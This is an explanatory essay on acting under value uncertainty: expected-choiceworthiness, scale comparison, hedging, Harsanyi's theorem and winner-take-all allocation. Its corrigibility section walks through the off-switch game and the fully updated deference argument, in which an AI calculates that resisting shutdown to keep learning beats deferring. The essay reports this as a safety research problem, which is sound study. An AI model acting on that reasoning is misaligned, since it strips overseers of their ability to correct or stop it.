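# Why maximizing expected value over uncertain values can leave an agent acting as if it were certain

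## Value hypotheses, credences and what it means to hedge

Value uncertainty is doubt about what is good, right or worth pursuing. Unlike doubt about facts, such as whether a drug works, it can remain after all the facts are known. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know exactly what the money would do in each case and still not know what she ought to do, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

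The best-known proposal for acting under such doubt is to divide one's confidence among several accounts of value and choose the action that does best on average. This is often a way of hedging, but in some cases an agent who follows the proposal behaves exactly like someone who has no doubts.

### The expected-value rule

A value hypothesis is one candidate account of what is valuable, such as a moral theory or a reward function of the kind engineers use to train AI systems. It assigns each available action a number, with higher numbers for better actions. Philosophers call this number the action's choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. A credence is the probability that the agent assigns to a hypothesis. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on aligning AI systems with human values, likewise treats each ethical theory as a function from actions to real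 numbers and gives each theory a credence between zero and one, with the credences summing to one.

The expected-value rule then works as follows. For each action, take the number that each hypothesis gives it, multiply that number by the credence in the hypothesis, and add up the results. Choose the action with the highest total. For hypotheses H1 to Hn, with credences c1 to cn and value functions V1 to Vn, the expected value of an action a is:

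EV(a) = c1 × V1(a) + c2 × V2(a) + … + cn × Vn(a)

Philosophers call this rule maximizing expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill and his co-authors defend it by analogy with expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under factual uncertainty, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. They see no reason to handle moral doubt differently from factual doubt. In one of their cases, Sophie is sure that she must not eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience (a factual question) or what personhood requires (a moral one). If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre.

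Some philosophers reject hedging between value hypotheses altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* classes Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden as externalists, who think that what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on their evidence about ordinary facts, whatever they believe about morality. Even if externalists are right about what people ought to do, the behavior of an agent that maximizes expected value over uncertain values is still a largely mathematical question.

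Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, offers a small case in which the rule does what its defenders want. An agent has credence 1/3 in Kantian ethics and 2/3 in classical utilitarianism, which tells people to maximize total welfare. She can avoid a trivial social awkwardness by lying. On the Kantian hypothesis, telling the truth scores 10 and lying scores −100. On the utilitarian hypothesis, telling the truth scores 1 and lying scores 2. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show the mechanism:

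- Telling the truth: (1/3 × 10) + (2/3 × 1) = 4
- Lying: (1/3 × −100) + (2/3 × 2) = −32

So the agent tells the truth, even though her credence that she ought to lie is two in three. She does so because the stakes are higher on the Kantian hypothesis, where the two options differ by 110 points, than on the utilitarian one, where they differ by one point.

Under a simpler rule, My Favourite Theory, the agent follows whichever hypothesis has the highest credence. Here she would lie, and she would still lie if the credences were 51% and 49%, however grave the lie might be on the less likely view. The rule's result also depends on how one counts theories. If the utilitarian share is divided equally among three variants that agree about this lie, each has a credence of only 2/9, and Kantian ethics becomes the favourite. The weighted average stays the same, provided that each variant scores the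 two options as the undivided theory did.

### Why the hypotheses need a shared scale

Baker's sum makes sense only if Kantian and utilitarian points measure the same thing. Factual uncertainty seldom raises this problem. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) observe in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that every outcome at a casino table comes in dollars. Moral theories have no obvious common unit. A theory's numbers may represent only the order of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, and multiplying all the numbers by the same positive constant preserves both.

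Rescaling one theory's scores can change which act has the highest expected value. If we divide Baker's Kantian scores by 100, truth-telling gets 0.1 and lying gets −1. Kantian ethics alone still ranks truth-telling above lying, but the expected value of telling the truth is now 0.7 and that of lying is 1.0, so the agent lies.

The same thing happens with theories that people actually hold. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes MacAskill's example of total utilitarianism, which values the sum of welfare, and average utilitarianism, which values welfare per person. If we fix the scale by assuming that the two theories agree about worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism determines almost every decision about population. If we instead assume that they agree about worlds with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism determines almost every real-world decision.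 The credences and each theory's ranking of the options are the same in both cases.

There are three main ways of getting a shared scale:

- **Common content:** find something that the hypotheses value equally, and use it as the unit.
- **Shared structure:** look only at the pattern of each hypothesis's numbers, for instance by rescaling them so that the best and worst options are equally far apart on every hypothesis (a form of normalization).
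- **A universal scale:** hold that all moral theories already assign amounts of one and the same quantity, much as rival physical theories can assign different masses to one object.

Value hypotheses are easiest to compare when they have common content. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, describes Clara, who is certain that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is too. If she has no doubt about how much a unit of pleasure is worth, she can measure value under both hypotheses in that unit. With credence p in the pleasure-only view, she counts pleasure in full and multiplies the value of beauty by 1 − p. MichaelA gives an example of the same form, in which Devon is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry. Devon is sure how much human pleasure matters but gives only 25% credence to the view that fish experiences matter as well. The fish curry scores −90 if fish experiences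 matter and 10 if they do not, while the tofu curry scores 5 either way. The expected values are −15 for the fish and 5 for the tofu, so Devon should buy the tofu.

This method does not obviously extend to hypotheses with little in common, such as Baker's pair. Kantian ethics sorts actions into those that satisfy the moral law and those that violate it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, it does not hold that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. Nissan-Rozen, in *Against Moral Hedging* (2015), goes further and argues that comparisons of moral value between theories are meaningless, which would undermine the expected-value rule altogether. Tarsney replies that if comparisons work in some cases, their failure in others is no reason to give up hedging where it is possible. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes that agents ask how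 much they desire an option, supposing that a theory is true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it.

The sceptics seem to have a strong case with pairs like Kantian ethics and utilitarianism, where any exchange rate looks invented. They are much less convincing about people like Clara and Devon, whose hypotheses differ on a single question.

### Three kinds of hedging

Moral hedging means letting hypotheses other than the one the agent considers most probable influence the choice. The term covers at least three different things, and a decision rule may achieve one without the others.

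An agent can hedge by choosing a compromise option, one that is not best under any hypothesis but is fairly good under several. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with Susan, a doctor who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would bring Anne to 50 units of welfare or Charlotte to 100, and the untreated patient would die. Splitting the vial would bring each of them to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. If it counts for nothing, treating Anne scores 50 and splitting scores 49. If it counts fully, treating Charlotte scores 100 and splitting scores 98. Splitting is not the best option in either case, but the expected-value rule picks it because its expected value is 73.5, against 50 for treating either patient alone.

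**Dividing resources.** Kaczmarek and his co-authors describe Jane, who is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Their intuition is that she should fund both, in proportion to her credences. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* reports that many people share the wish to "split the pot" in such cases, and argues that the expected-value rule cannot account for it. The essay also distinguishes this kind of hedging from diversifying within a single value hypothesis. If the first donations to a cause do the most good, someone with no moral doubts may still spread money over several causes.

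Dividing resources can also be the worst thing to do. In another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and there is time to block only one shaft fully with bricks. The agent is torn between the view that all the animals count equally and the view that a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. Splitting the bricks between the shafts would wash debris into both and kill every animal. The compromise is to leave both shafts open, which would save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries and is second best on either view.

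Hedging can mean staying cautious or keeping options open. In the seventeenth century the Jansenists, a strict movement in Catholic theology, held that people should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. A milder form of caution is to learn more before acting. Suppose that Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, explaining what she came to believe about chimpanzees after long reflection. On either hypothesis, paying for the letter and then treating the right patient is slightly worse than treating that patient straight away. Yet buying the letter seems sensible, and it can be the right choice under the rule. If the letter were certain to settle the question, Susan's expected score before the fee would be 75 (an even chance of 50 or 100), which is 1.5 more than she gets by splitting the drug. She should buy it as long as the $5 is worth less to her than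 1.5 units of welfare.

### Acting as if certain

An agent acts as if certain when it chooses what an agent sure of one hypothesis would choose. The definition covers only choices, so someone with 40% credence in a hypothesis can act exactly like someone certain of it. The philosopher Jacob Ross similarly defines "accepting" a theory as aiming to choose whatever would be best if the theory were true. Susan accepts neither of her theories when she splits the drug. An agent that follows My Favourite Theory, by contrast, always acts as if certain.

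By this definition, Baker's truth-teller also acts as if certain, since she does what a convinced Kantian would do. She has only two options, and each is best under one hypothesis, so either choice would match that of someone certain of one hypothesis. She still hedges in the broad sense, because a hypothesis that she thinks is probably false changes her decision. Testing whether a rule can do more than follow one hypothesis requires a case with a middle option or a resource that the agent can divide.

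Suppose a steward has 100 units of resources to divide among projects of kinds 1, 2 and 3, and has credence 0.40 in hypothesis H1, 0.35 in H2 and 0.25 in H3. Under H1, each unit spent on projects of kind 1 is worth one point, and units spent on the other two kinds are worth nothing. H2 and H3 favor kinds 2 and 3 in the same way. A point is worth the same under all three hypotheses, so the problem of scale does not arise. The steward can also fund a compromise project, which is worth 0.7 points per unit under every hypothesis.

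| All 100 units go to | H1 (0.40) | H2 (0.35) | H3 (0.25) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Kind 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 35 |
| Kind 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| Compromise project | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The compromise project scores 70, against 40 for the best specialized plan. A steward who was sure of H1 would put everything into kind 1 and see the compromise as a loss of 30 points, and a steward sure of H2 or H3 would do the same with the corresponding kind. The uncertain steward chooses the compromise, so the expected-value rule leads to hedging here. It can fail to do so in several ways.

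## Why a weighted average of value hypotheses acts as one fixed objective

We can explain the steward's choice of the compromise project without mentioning uncertainty. A second steward might be certain that a unit of resources is worth 0.40 points in a project of kind 1, 0.35 in kind 2, 0.25 in kind 3 and 0.70 in the compromise project. For the four plans in the table, this steward gets totals of 40, 35, 25 and 70, the same as the uncertain steward's expected values. The two stewards will make the same choice from any set of plans.

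The second steward is certain of the mean objective, the single value function you get by averaging the value hypotheses, weighted by credence. Every agent that follows the expected-value rule has such a counterpart, as long as the agent cannot learn more about which hypothesis is true.

### The proof

Suppose that action a leads to outcome o with probability p(o | a), and that hypothesis Hi gives the outcome a value vi(o). According to Hi, the action is worth the average value of its possible outcomes:

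Vi(a) = Σo p(o | a) × vi(o)

The expected-value rule then averages these figures over the hypotheses, using the credences ci:

EV(a) = Σi ci × Σo p(o | a) × vi(o)

The order of addition makes no difference to a finite sum, so we can collect the terms by outcome instead of by hypothesis:

EV(a) = Σo p(o | a) × [Σi ci × vi(o)]

The term in brackets is a single number for each outcome, m(o), that does not depend on the action. The function m is the mean objective, and the whole expression is the action's expected value for an agent who is certain of m. The uncertain agent and the agent certain of m give every action the same expected value, so they rank all actions in the same order.

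This step uses linearity of expectation. The proof also applies to long plans, because an "outcome" can be a whole history of events whose rewards the agent adds up.

The proof assumes that the hypotheses share a scale, that the agent's credences stay the same whatever it does, and that p(o | a) is the same whichever hypothesis is true. The last assumption fails when the world contains evidence about values. For example, if a person smiles at an outcome only when H1 is true, an agent that sees the smile should raise its credence in H1.

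Researchers who build agents with uncertain reward functions have known about this equivalence for some time. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward function an engineer writes down as evidence about the one she meant, and infer a probability distribution over the possibilities. They point out in their appendix that maximizing expected reward would ignore the uncertainty they had inferred, since it amounts to planning with the mean of the distribution. Their rewards are weighted sums of features such as the type of terrain, so taking the mean amounts to averaging the weights. A robot that thinks it equally likely that it loses one point or three for each step on grass will move exactly like a robot that is sure it loses two. They chose a risk-averse planner for this reason.

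The same thing happens in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, where an agent watches an expert and infers what the expert is trying to achieve. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to derive a probability distribution over reward functions from the expert's actions. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, note that such methods often optimize only the mean reward function or the most probable one. Planning for the most probable reward function corresponds to My Favourite Theory and ignores every other hypothesis, whereas planning for the mean gives all of them some influence.

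### What the average keeps and what it loses

Averaging discards information about how much the hypotheses disagree over an action's value. Suppose one action is worth 10 points under every hypothesis, and another is worth 110 under hypotheses that hold half of the agent's credence and −90 under the rest. Both have a mean of 10, so the agent is indifferent between them. An observer who sees only the agent's choices cannot tell whether it is divided between strongly opposed views or certain of a moderate one.

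Each hypothesis still affects the average in proportion to its credence. H3 has the lowest credence of the three, but if the steward came to think the compromise project was worthless under H3, the project's mean value would fall from 0.70 to 0.525 points per unit. The project would still have the highest mean value, but by a smaller margin.

Being certain of the mean objective also differs from being certain of one of the hypotheses. Susan, the doctor with one vial and two patients, has a mean objective that counts a chimpanzee's welfare half as much as a human's. Neither of her hypotheses uses that weight, but someone certain of it would split the drug as she does, without intending to hedge.

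So the equivalence does not by itself rule out hedging. The agent will choose a compromise option whenever that option has the highest mean value. But it will never accept a lower mean in return for less disagreement among the hypotheses. To the extent that people hedge because they dislike that disagreement itself, the expected-value rule does not account for their reason.

### Arguments for averaging

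Defenders of the rule can count it as a merit that the rule reduces to one objective. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) show what can go wrong without one. They consider a rule called My Favourite Option, under which people choose the option most likely to be right. In one example, Ursula divides her credence almost equally among three theories, which score four options as follows, with the weighted averages in the last column.

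| Option | T1 (33%) | T2 (33%) | T3 (34%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.68 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.32 |
| A′ | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |

Ursula starts with A. She swaps it for B, which is better according to T2 and T3. She then swaps B for C, which is better according to T1 and T2, and C for A′, which is better according to T1 and T3. All three theories rank A′ below A, and someone could repeat the cycle to leave her with something even worse. Under the expected-value rule, she would have refused the first swap.

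This argument supports having a single fixed objective more than it supports averaging. My Favourite Theory would also protect Ursula, since it follows one theory throughout. MacAskill and Ord object that this rule's verdict depends on how one counts theories. In their extreme example, Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to worse-off people. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, although she is almost certain that it gives the wrong answer.

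MacAskill and Ord's positive argument is the analogy with factual uncertainty. One objection is that moral truths, if there are any, are necessary truths, so it makes no sense to speak of the chance that a moral theory is true. They reply that we can be uncertain about necessary truths in mathematics too. The thousandth digit of π could not have been different, but someone who has not worked it out should have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7, and should pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is.

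MacAskill and Ord claim only that people should treat uncertainty about values the same way they treat uncertainty about facts. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory of rational choice that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. If that theory is right for uncertainty about facts, MacAskill and Ord would apply it to uncertainty about values too. An agent following it would care how much an action's value varies across the hypotheses, so it would not act as if the weighted average were its one fixed objective.

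Critics also complain that the rule is too demanding. Peter Singer argues that failing to give a large part of one's income to the very poor is as bad as walking past a drowning child. Even people who reject the argument should have some credence in it, and the rule may require them to give. MacAskill and Ord answer that the demandingness of Singer's view is already a reason to have low credence in it, so also using it to reject the rule counts it twice. They roughly estimate that someone with at least 10% credence in Singer's view should give, and that someone with less than 1% may keep the money.

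### Harsanyi's theorem

A more formal argument adapts a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi was concerned with how a society should combine the preferences of its members. If we put value hypotheses in place of the members and the uncertain agent in place of society, the premises become:

1. Each value hypothesis ranks lotteries over outcomes in line with the axioms of expected utility theory.
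2. The agent's overall ranking also obeys those axioms.
3. The agent respects unanimity. If every hypothesis ranks two lotteries as equally good, so does the agent, and if every hypothesis ranks one above the other, so does the agent.

The axioms require a ranking to be complete (it compares any two lotteries) and transitive. They also require independence, meaning that mixing two lotteries with the same third one never reverses their order, and continuity, which rules out any outcome that is infinitely better than another.

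It follows that the agent's value function must be a weighted sum of the hypotheses' value functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices. Each lottery can be described by the list of its values under the different hypotheses. By unanimity, two lotteries with the same list are equally good for the agent, so the agent's value for a lottery depends only on the list. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, the value of the toss under each hypothesis is midway between the values of the two lotteries. The agent obeys the same axioms, so its value for the toss is also midway between its values for the two lotteries. With a biased coin, the midpoint is replaced by the average weighted by the coin's probabilities. A function that preserves weighted averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant.

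For anyone who accepts its premises, the theorem rules out every method of combining the hypotheses except a weighted sum. It does not show that the weights are the agent's credences, because multiplying a hypothesis's numbers by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves every choice unchanged. Getting from the theorem to the expected-value rule requires a further assumption, that the weights equal the agent's credences when the hypotheses' values are measured on some shared scale. That assumption brings back all the difficulties of comparing theories.

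A critic can deny any of the three premises. Some moral views conflict with the first. For example, if no amount of benefit could justify a murder, then murder is infinitely worse than a lost benefit, and such a view's ranking violates continuity.

The second premise can also be disputed. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that AI systems should give up both completeness and continuity. They reject completeness because a person who must choose between two options she cannot compare may choose differently on different days, and a machine that expects complete preferences will then take her for irrational. They reject continuity because a machine should obey a shutdown command however valuable its current task is, and no finite penalty for disobedience guarantees that.

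The independence axiom can also be challenged. Suppose a steward has equal credence in H1 and H2 and must give everything to the project favored by one of them. Many people would think it fairer to toss a coin than simply to pick. But since the two projects are equally good, the axiom implies that the toss can be no better than either. Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection to Harsanyi's original argument in 1967.

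Unanimity is the hardest premise to give up, but it is less compelling when the hypotheses also include different beliefs about facts. A religious ethic and a secular one might both favor a law because each includes predictions about the law's effects that the other rules out. Their agreement then gives the agent little reason to support the law. When the hypotheses differ only about values, as the steward's do, unanimity seems very hard to reject. The main dispute is whether an agent's attitude to moral risk has to satisfy independence and continuity.

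### When the agent can learn

Everything so far assumes that the agent must act on its present credences. The equivalence breaks down if it can find out more first.

Without the compromise project, the steward has only the three specialized kinds, and the best plan is to put all 100 units into kind 1, for an expected value of 40. If the steward could first use k units to learn which hypothesis is true, the remaining units could all go into the right kind of project, where each is sure to be worth a point, for a total of 100 − k points. This is better than 40 as long as k is less than 60, so the steward should use up to 60 units to learn the answer. With the compromise project available, the best plan without learning the answer is worth 70, so the steward should use at most 30 units to learn it.

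The second steward, who is certain of the mean objective, would pay nothing. This steward values a unit in kind 1 at 0.40 points, and no discovery about H1, H2 or H3 could change that. The two stewards act alike when they must spend immediately, but very differently when they can learn more about the hypotheses first.

Let a* be the action with the highest expected value. Under each hypothesis, the best action is at least as good as a*. So an agent that learns the truth before acting scores at least as well on average as one that takes a*, and strictly better unless a* is best under every hypothesis with nonzero credence. Decision theorists call the difference the value of information. It depends on whether the hypotheses disagree about the best action, which the mean objective does not record.

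Partial answers can be valuable too. Suppose the steward could learn only whether H1 is true. There is a 40% chance that it is, in which case each remaining unit would be worth a full point. If it is false, the credence in H2 would rise to 0.35/0.60, or about 58%, and the steward would fund kind 2. A remaining unit would therefore be worth 0.75 points on average, so the steward should be willing to spend up to about 47 units on the answer. Evidence that shifted the credences but always left H1 most probable would be worthless, because the steward would fund kind 1 anyway.

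### The off-switch game

A machine may have a reason to let a human overrule it if the human knows more about the true objective. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) built a small model of this idea in *The Off-Switch Game*. They start from the equivalence between being uncertain about a reward function and having the expected reward function, which holds only if the agent can learn nothing further. They argue that the agent can learn from a human reaching for the off switch.

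In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, and only the human knows U. The robot aims to do what is best for the human and has three choices. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields zero. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot has 60% credence that U is 10 and 40% credence that U is −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the human is perfectly rational, waiting has an expected value of 6, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the human is rational. Waiting is better whenever the robot gives some credence to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if the robot is 99% confident that the action is good.

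The result depends on the link between the human's choice and U. If the robot treated that choice as random and unrelated to U, waiting could never beat the better of its other two options.

Whether the robot should wait also depends on how reliable the human is. Suppose the human makes the right decision with probability q, whatever U is. In the example, waiting is worth 10q − 4, which beats acting at once only if q is above 0.6. If the robot were 95% confident that the action was good, q would have to be above 0.95. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot defers only to a human who is more reliable than its own best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and should not let the toddler switch it off.

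For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a formula for the advantage of waiting:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The variance doesn't affect the choices of an agent that cannot learn, but in this formula it multiplies the only term that favors deferring. As the variance shrinks towards zero, deferring is worthwhile only if the human is perfectly rational.

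Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that exaggerated doubt reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore cannot simply make a robot as uncertain as possible.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) tests whether the result extends to a robot that learns a human's utilities from her stated preferences. If she is only boundedly rational, representing its own uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to leave its off switch alone.

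*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In one example, an assistant has code that deletes a user's files but works on only one of two versions of the operating system. The user knows which version is running, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. Running the right code is worth 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. Running new code on the old version crashes the computer and is worth -5, while running old code on the new version is worth -1. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks first, the best the pair can expect is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they can expect 1.75. So a machine may do best by acting without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues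 also show that giving the human more information can sometimes make the machine defer less.

A robot may also fail to learn because it misreads what the human is doing. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. The next block must go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B. A standard goal-inferring robot assumes that the person acts as if she were working alone. When she places a block at the side, the robot reasons that someone building A would certainly have done this and someone building B would have done it half the time, so it only doubles the odds of A. If it began with 30% credence in A, it now has 46%, so it places the next block for B and ruins the structure. Whenever it starts with more than two-thirds credence in the wrong shape,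 the person cannot stop it.

Their remedy is a robot that assumes the person knows it is watching. Someone who wanted B would then place her block on top, where the robot could not mistake her meaning, so a block at the side is a clear sign that she wants A. In the class of games they analyze, one such move is enough to show the robot what the person wants, whatever it believed at first.

These examples are tiny, and for years so were all assistance games, in which a machine helps a human whose goal it must infer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach up to building houses in a version of Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. Their assistant predicts the human's goal and next actions, and uses those predictions to plan. With simulated humans, it built about 27% of each house and cut the number of actions the human needed from 200 to 158.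 Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others that were wrong in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models like this too, with the goal task hidden from the model so that it would benefit from asking clarifying questions.

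### Fully updated deference

The best-known objection to relying on uncertainty for safety comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who call it the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that gives equal credence to three views of what humans want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the AI starts making blue paperclips, a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, so the AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong. If it now picks one of the other two, it can expect half of the greatest possible value, and making some of each is no better. If humans would achieve more than half without it, the AI should let the programmer switch it off.

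But the AI can also resist being switched off, keep studying humans until it knows which view is right, and then act. Suppose the greatest possible value is 100, humans alone would achieve 60, and further study reduces the value achieved by 10. Then guessing is worth 50, being switched off is worth 60, and resisting is worth 90. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist now, while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their paper, noting that if the switch is not the only source of information, the robot may gain by disabling it, learning what it needs and then deciding.

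Once the AI has learned all that is worth learning, the proof at the start of this section applies to whatever doubt remains. The AI then maximizes the average of its value hypotheses, weighted by its final credences, as if that average had always been its only objective. Making human behavior uninformative, so that the AI can never finish learning, doesn't help, because the AI defers only when human decisions give it evidence about the true objective.

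One of the replies from Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games, is that the paperclip example assumes its conclusion. For the AI to be sure that humans want office supplies, its designers would have to have given every other possibility a probability of zero. With a broad enough starting distribution, the AI would converge on something close to the truth, and even if its final objective were 0.1% off, it might still give humans 99.9% of what they could have had. Yudkowsky answered that for any learning rule people now know how to write down, the mean would end up far from human values, and maximizing it would destroy everything humans care about.

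Russell also pointed out that "keep observing" is itself an action. It might use scarce resources or block a railway line, so the AI should ask permission to observe too, unless it is certain that observing is harmless. This seems right, but it gives the AI a reason to ask only while the human's answer could give it information that it could not get more easily in another way.

Another reply is that it may not matter if the AI loses its reason to defer. A good parent does not obey a toddler who says in a rage that he wishes his parents were dead. If an AI had learned what people value, being able to switch it off would matter much less. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* allows that this might be acceptable if the AI has learned human preferences perfectly, but warns that a mistake in the AI's model can produce the wrong probabilities. The learning might also last a very long time. An agent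 with a billion years ahead of it could study one question about values for a thousand years and use only a millionth of its time, and it would have good reason to do so if the stakes were high enough. But it need not leave humans in control while it studies.

On balance, the objection succeeds against the claim that uncertainty makes an AI safe to correct even if its designers get other things wrong. Uncertainty gives an AI a reason to defer while humans are its best source of information, but that reason is weakest when the AI has become confident in the wrong objective, which is when people would most want to intervene. The objection does not show that this will happen. That depends on whether the true objective is among the AI's hypotheses and whether the AI interprets the evidence correctly.

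There may also be no true objective to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values have no common measure. If he is right, humans have no single utility function. An assistance game represents uncertainty about which utility function humans have, but not about whether they have one.

Some researchers have proposed agents whose deference doesn't depend on uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues would give shutdown instructions strict priority over every other goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds a separate reward for keeping the off switch working, and proves that the agent will then wait for the human in cases where an ordinary maximizer of expected reward would not. It also proves that being open to correction and being beneficial are logically independent, so an agent could leave its off switch intact and still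 do more harm than good.

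## How extreme actions favoured by a single hypothesis win

The steward hedged only because a good compromise project was available. Without it, the plan with the highest expected value is to put all 100 units into kind 1, which has an expected value of 40. Dividing the units in proportion to credence would score 40 if H1 is true, 35 if H2 is true and 25 if H3 is true, for an expected value of 34.5. Maximizing expected value therefore leads to a winner-take-all allocation, in which the projects that H2 and H3 favor get nothing even though the steward gives those two hypotheses a combined credence of 60%.

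### Why linear objectives lead to extremes

A unit adds 0.40 points of expected value in kind 1 and 0.35 in kind 2, however many units each kind already has. Moving a unit from kind 2 to kind 1 therefore always gains 0.05 points, so the steward has no reason to stop before kind 2 is empty. The possible divisions form a triangle whose corners are the three all-or-nothing plans. Expected value is linear on this triangle, like the height of a tilted board, so it is highest at a corner, or along a whole edge if two corners tie.

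A tiny change in credence can therefore move the whole allocation. If the steward had credence 0.376 in H1 and 0.374 in H2, all 100 units would go to kind 1. If new evidence swapped the two credences, all 100 units would go to kind 2. The best plan's expected value would still be 37.6, but its score if H1 is true would drop from 100 to zero.

The same geometry applies to agents that act over time. Reinforcement learning usually models them with a Markov decision process, in which the agent moves between states, and each action brings a reward and affects which state comes next. The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible frequencies form a many-sided solid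 whose corners are deterministic policies, which never choose at random. Because expected reward is linear in these frequencies, at least one deterministic policy is always optimal. An agent that maximizes a mean reward therefore never needs to randomize between hypotheses, though a deterministic policy can still serve several of them, for instance by visiting several places in turn.

Something similar happens when developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards responses with a high predicted reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another. These percentages are shares of people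 rather than credences, but expected reward is again linear, this time in the probabilities the language model gives to the responses. A model that maximizes only expected reward will therefore give the majority's response every time.

### Armstrong's robot

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that winner-take-all behavior can be more reasonable than it looks. He imagines a robot that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. It has 50.1% credence that each turn in the left-hand square is worth a point, and 49.9% credence that each turn in the right-hand square is worth a point. It cannot learn more about which is true, so its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

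Suppose the robot starts in a square between the two and has 100 turns. Going left and staying scores 100 if the left-hand hypothesis is true and nothing otherwise, for an expected value of 50.1. The robot could instead spend 50 turns on the left, one crossing the middle and 49 on the right. This has a lower expected value, about 49.5, because the crossing wastes a turn and the right-hand square is slightly less likely to be the valuable one.

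Armstrong then considers how the choice looks to someone whose favoured hypothesis could lose. Suppose this person cares only about turns in the right-hand square and does not yet know which hypothesis the robot will find more probable. If the chances are even, winner-take-all gives a half chance of 100 turns, or 50 on average, while sharing gives about 49.5. So the person should endorse winner-take-all, and so should someone who cares only about the left-hand square. Either would have grounds to object only after learning the robot's credences.

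As Armstrong points out, a robot that always followed the less probable hypothesis, or picked one at random, would look just as good to both people beforehand. So the argument supports sticking to one hypothesis, but we still need the expected-value rule to justify choosing the more probable one.

The argument also works only if the hypotheses are equally likely to be the favorite. Armstrong thinks the chances are often uneven, because the true account of what humans value is probably complicated and methods for learning values tend to favor simple hypotheses. If the right-hand hypothesis had only a 10% chance of being the favorite, its supporter could expect 10 turns from winner-take-all and about 49 from sharing.

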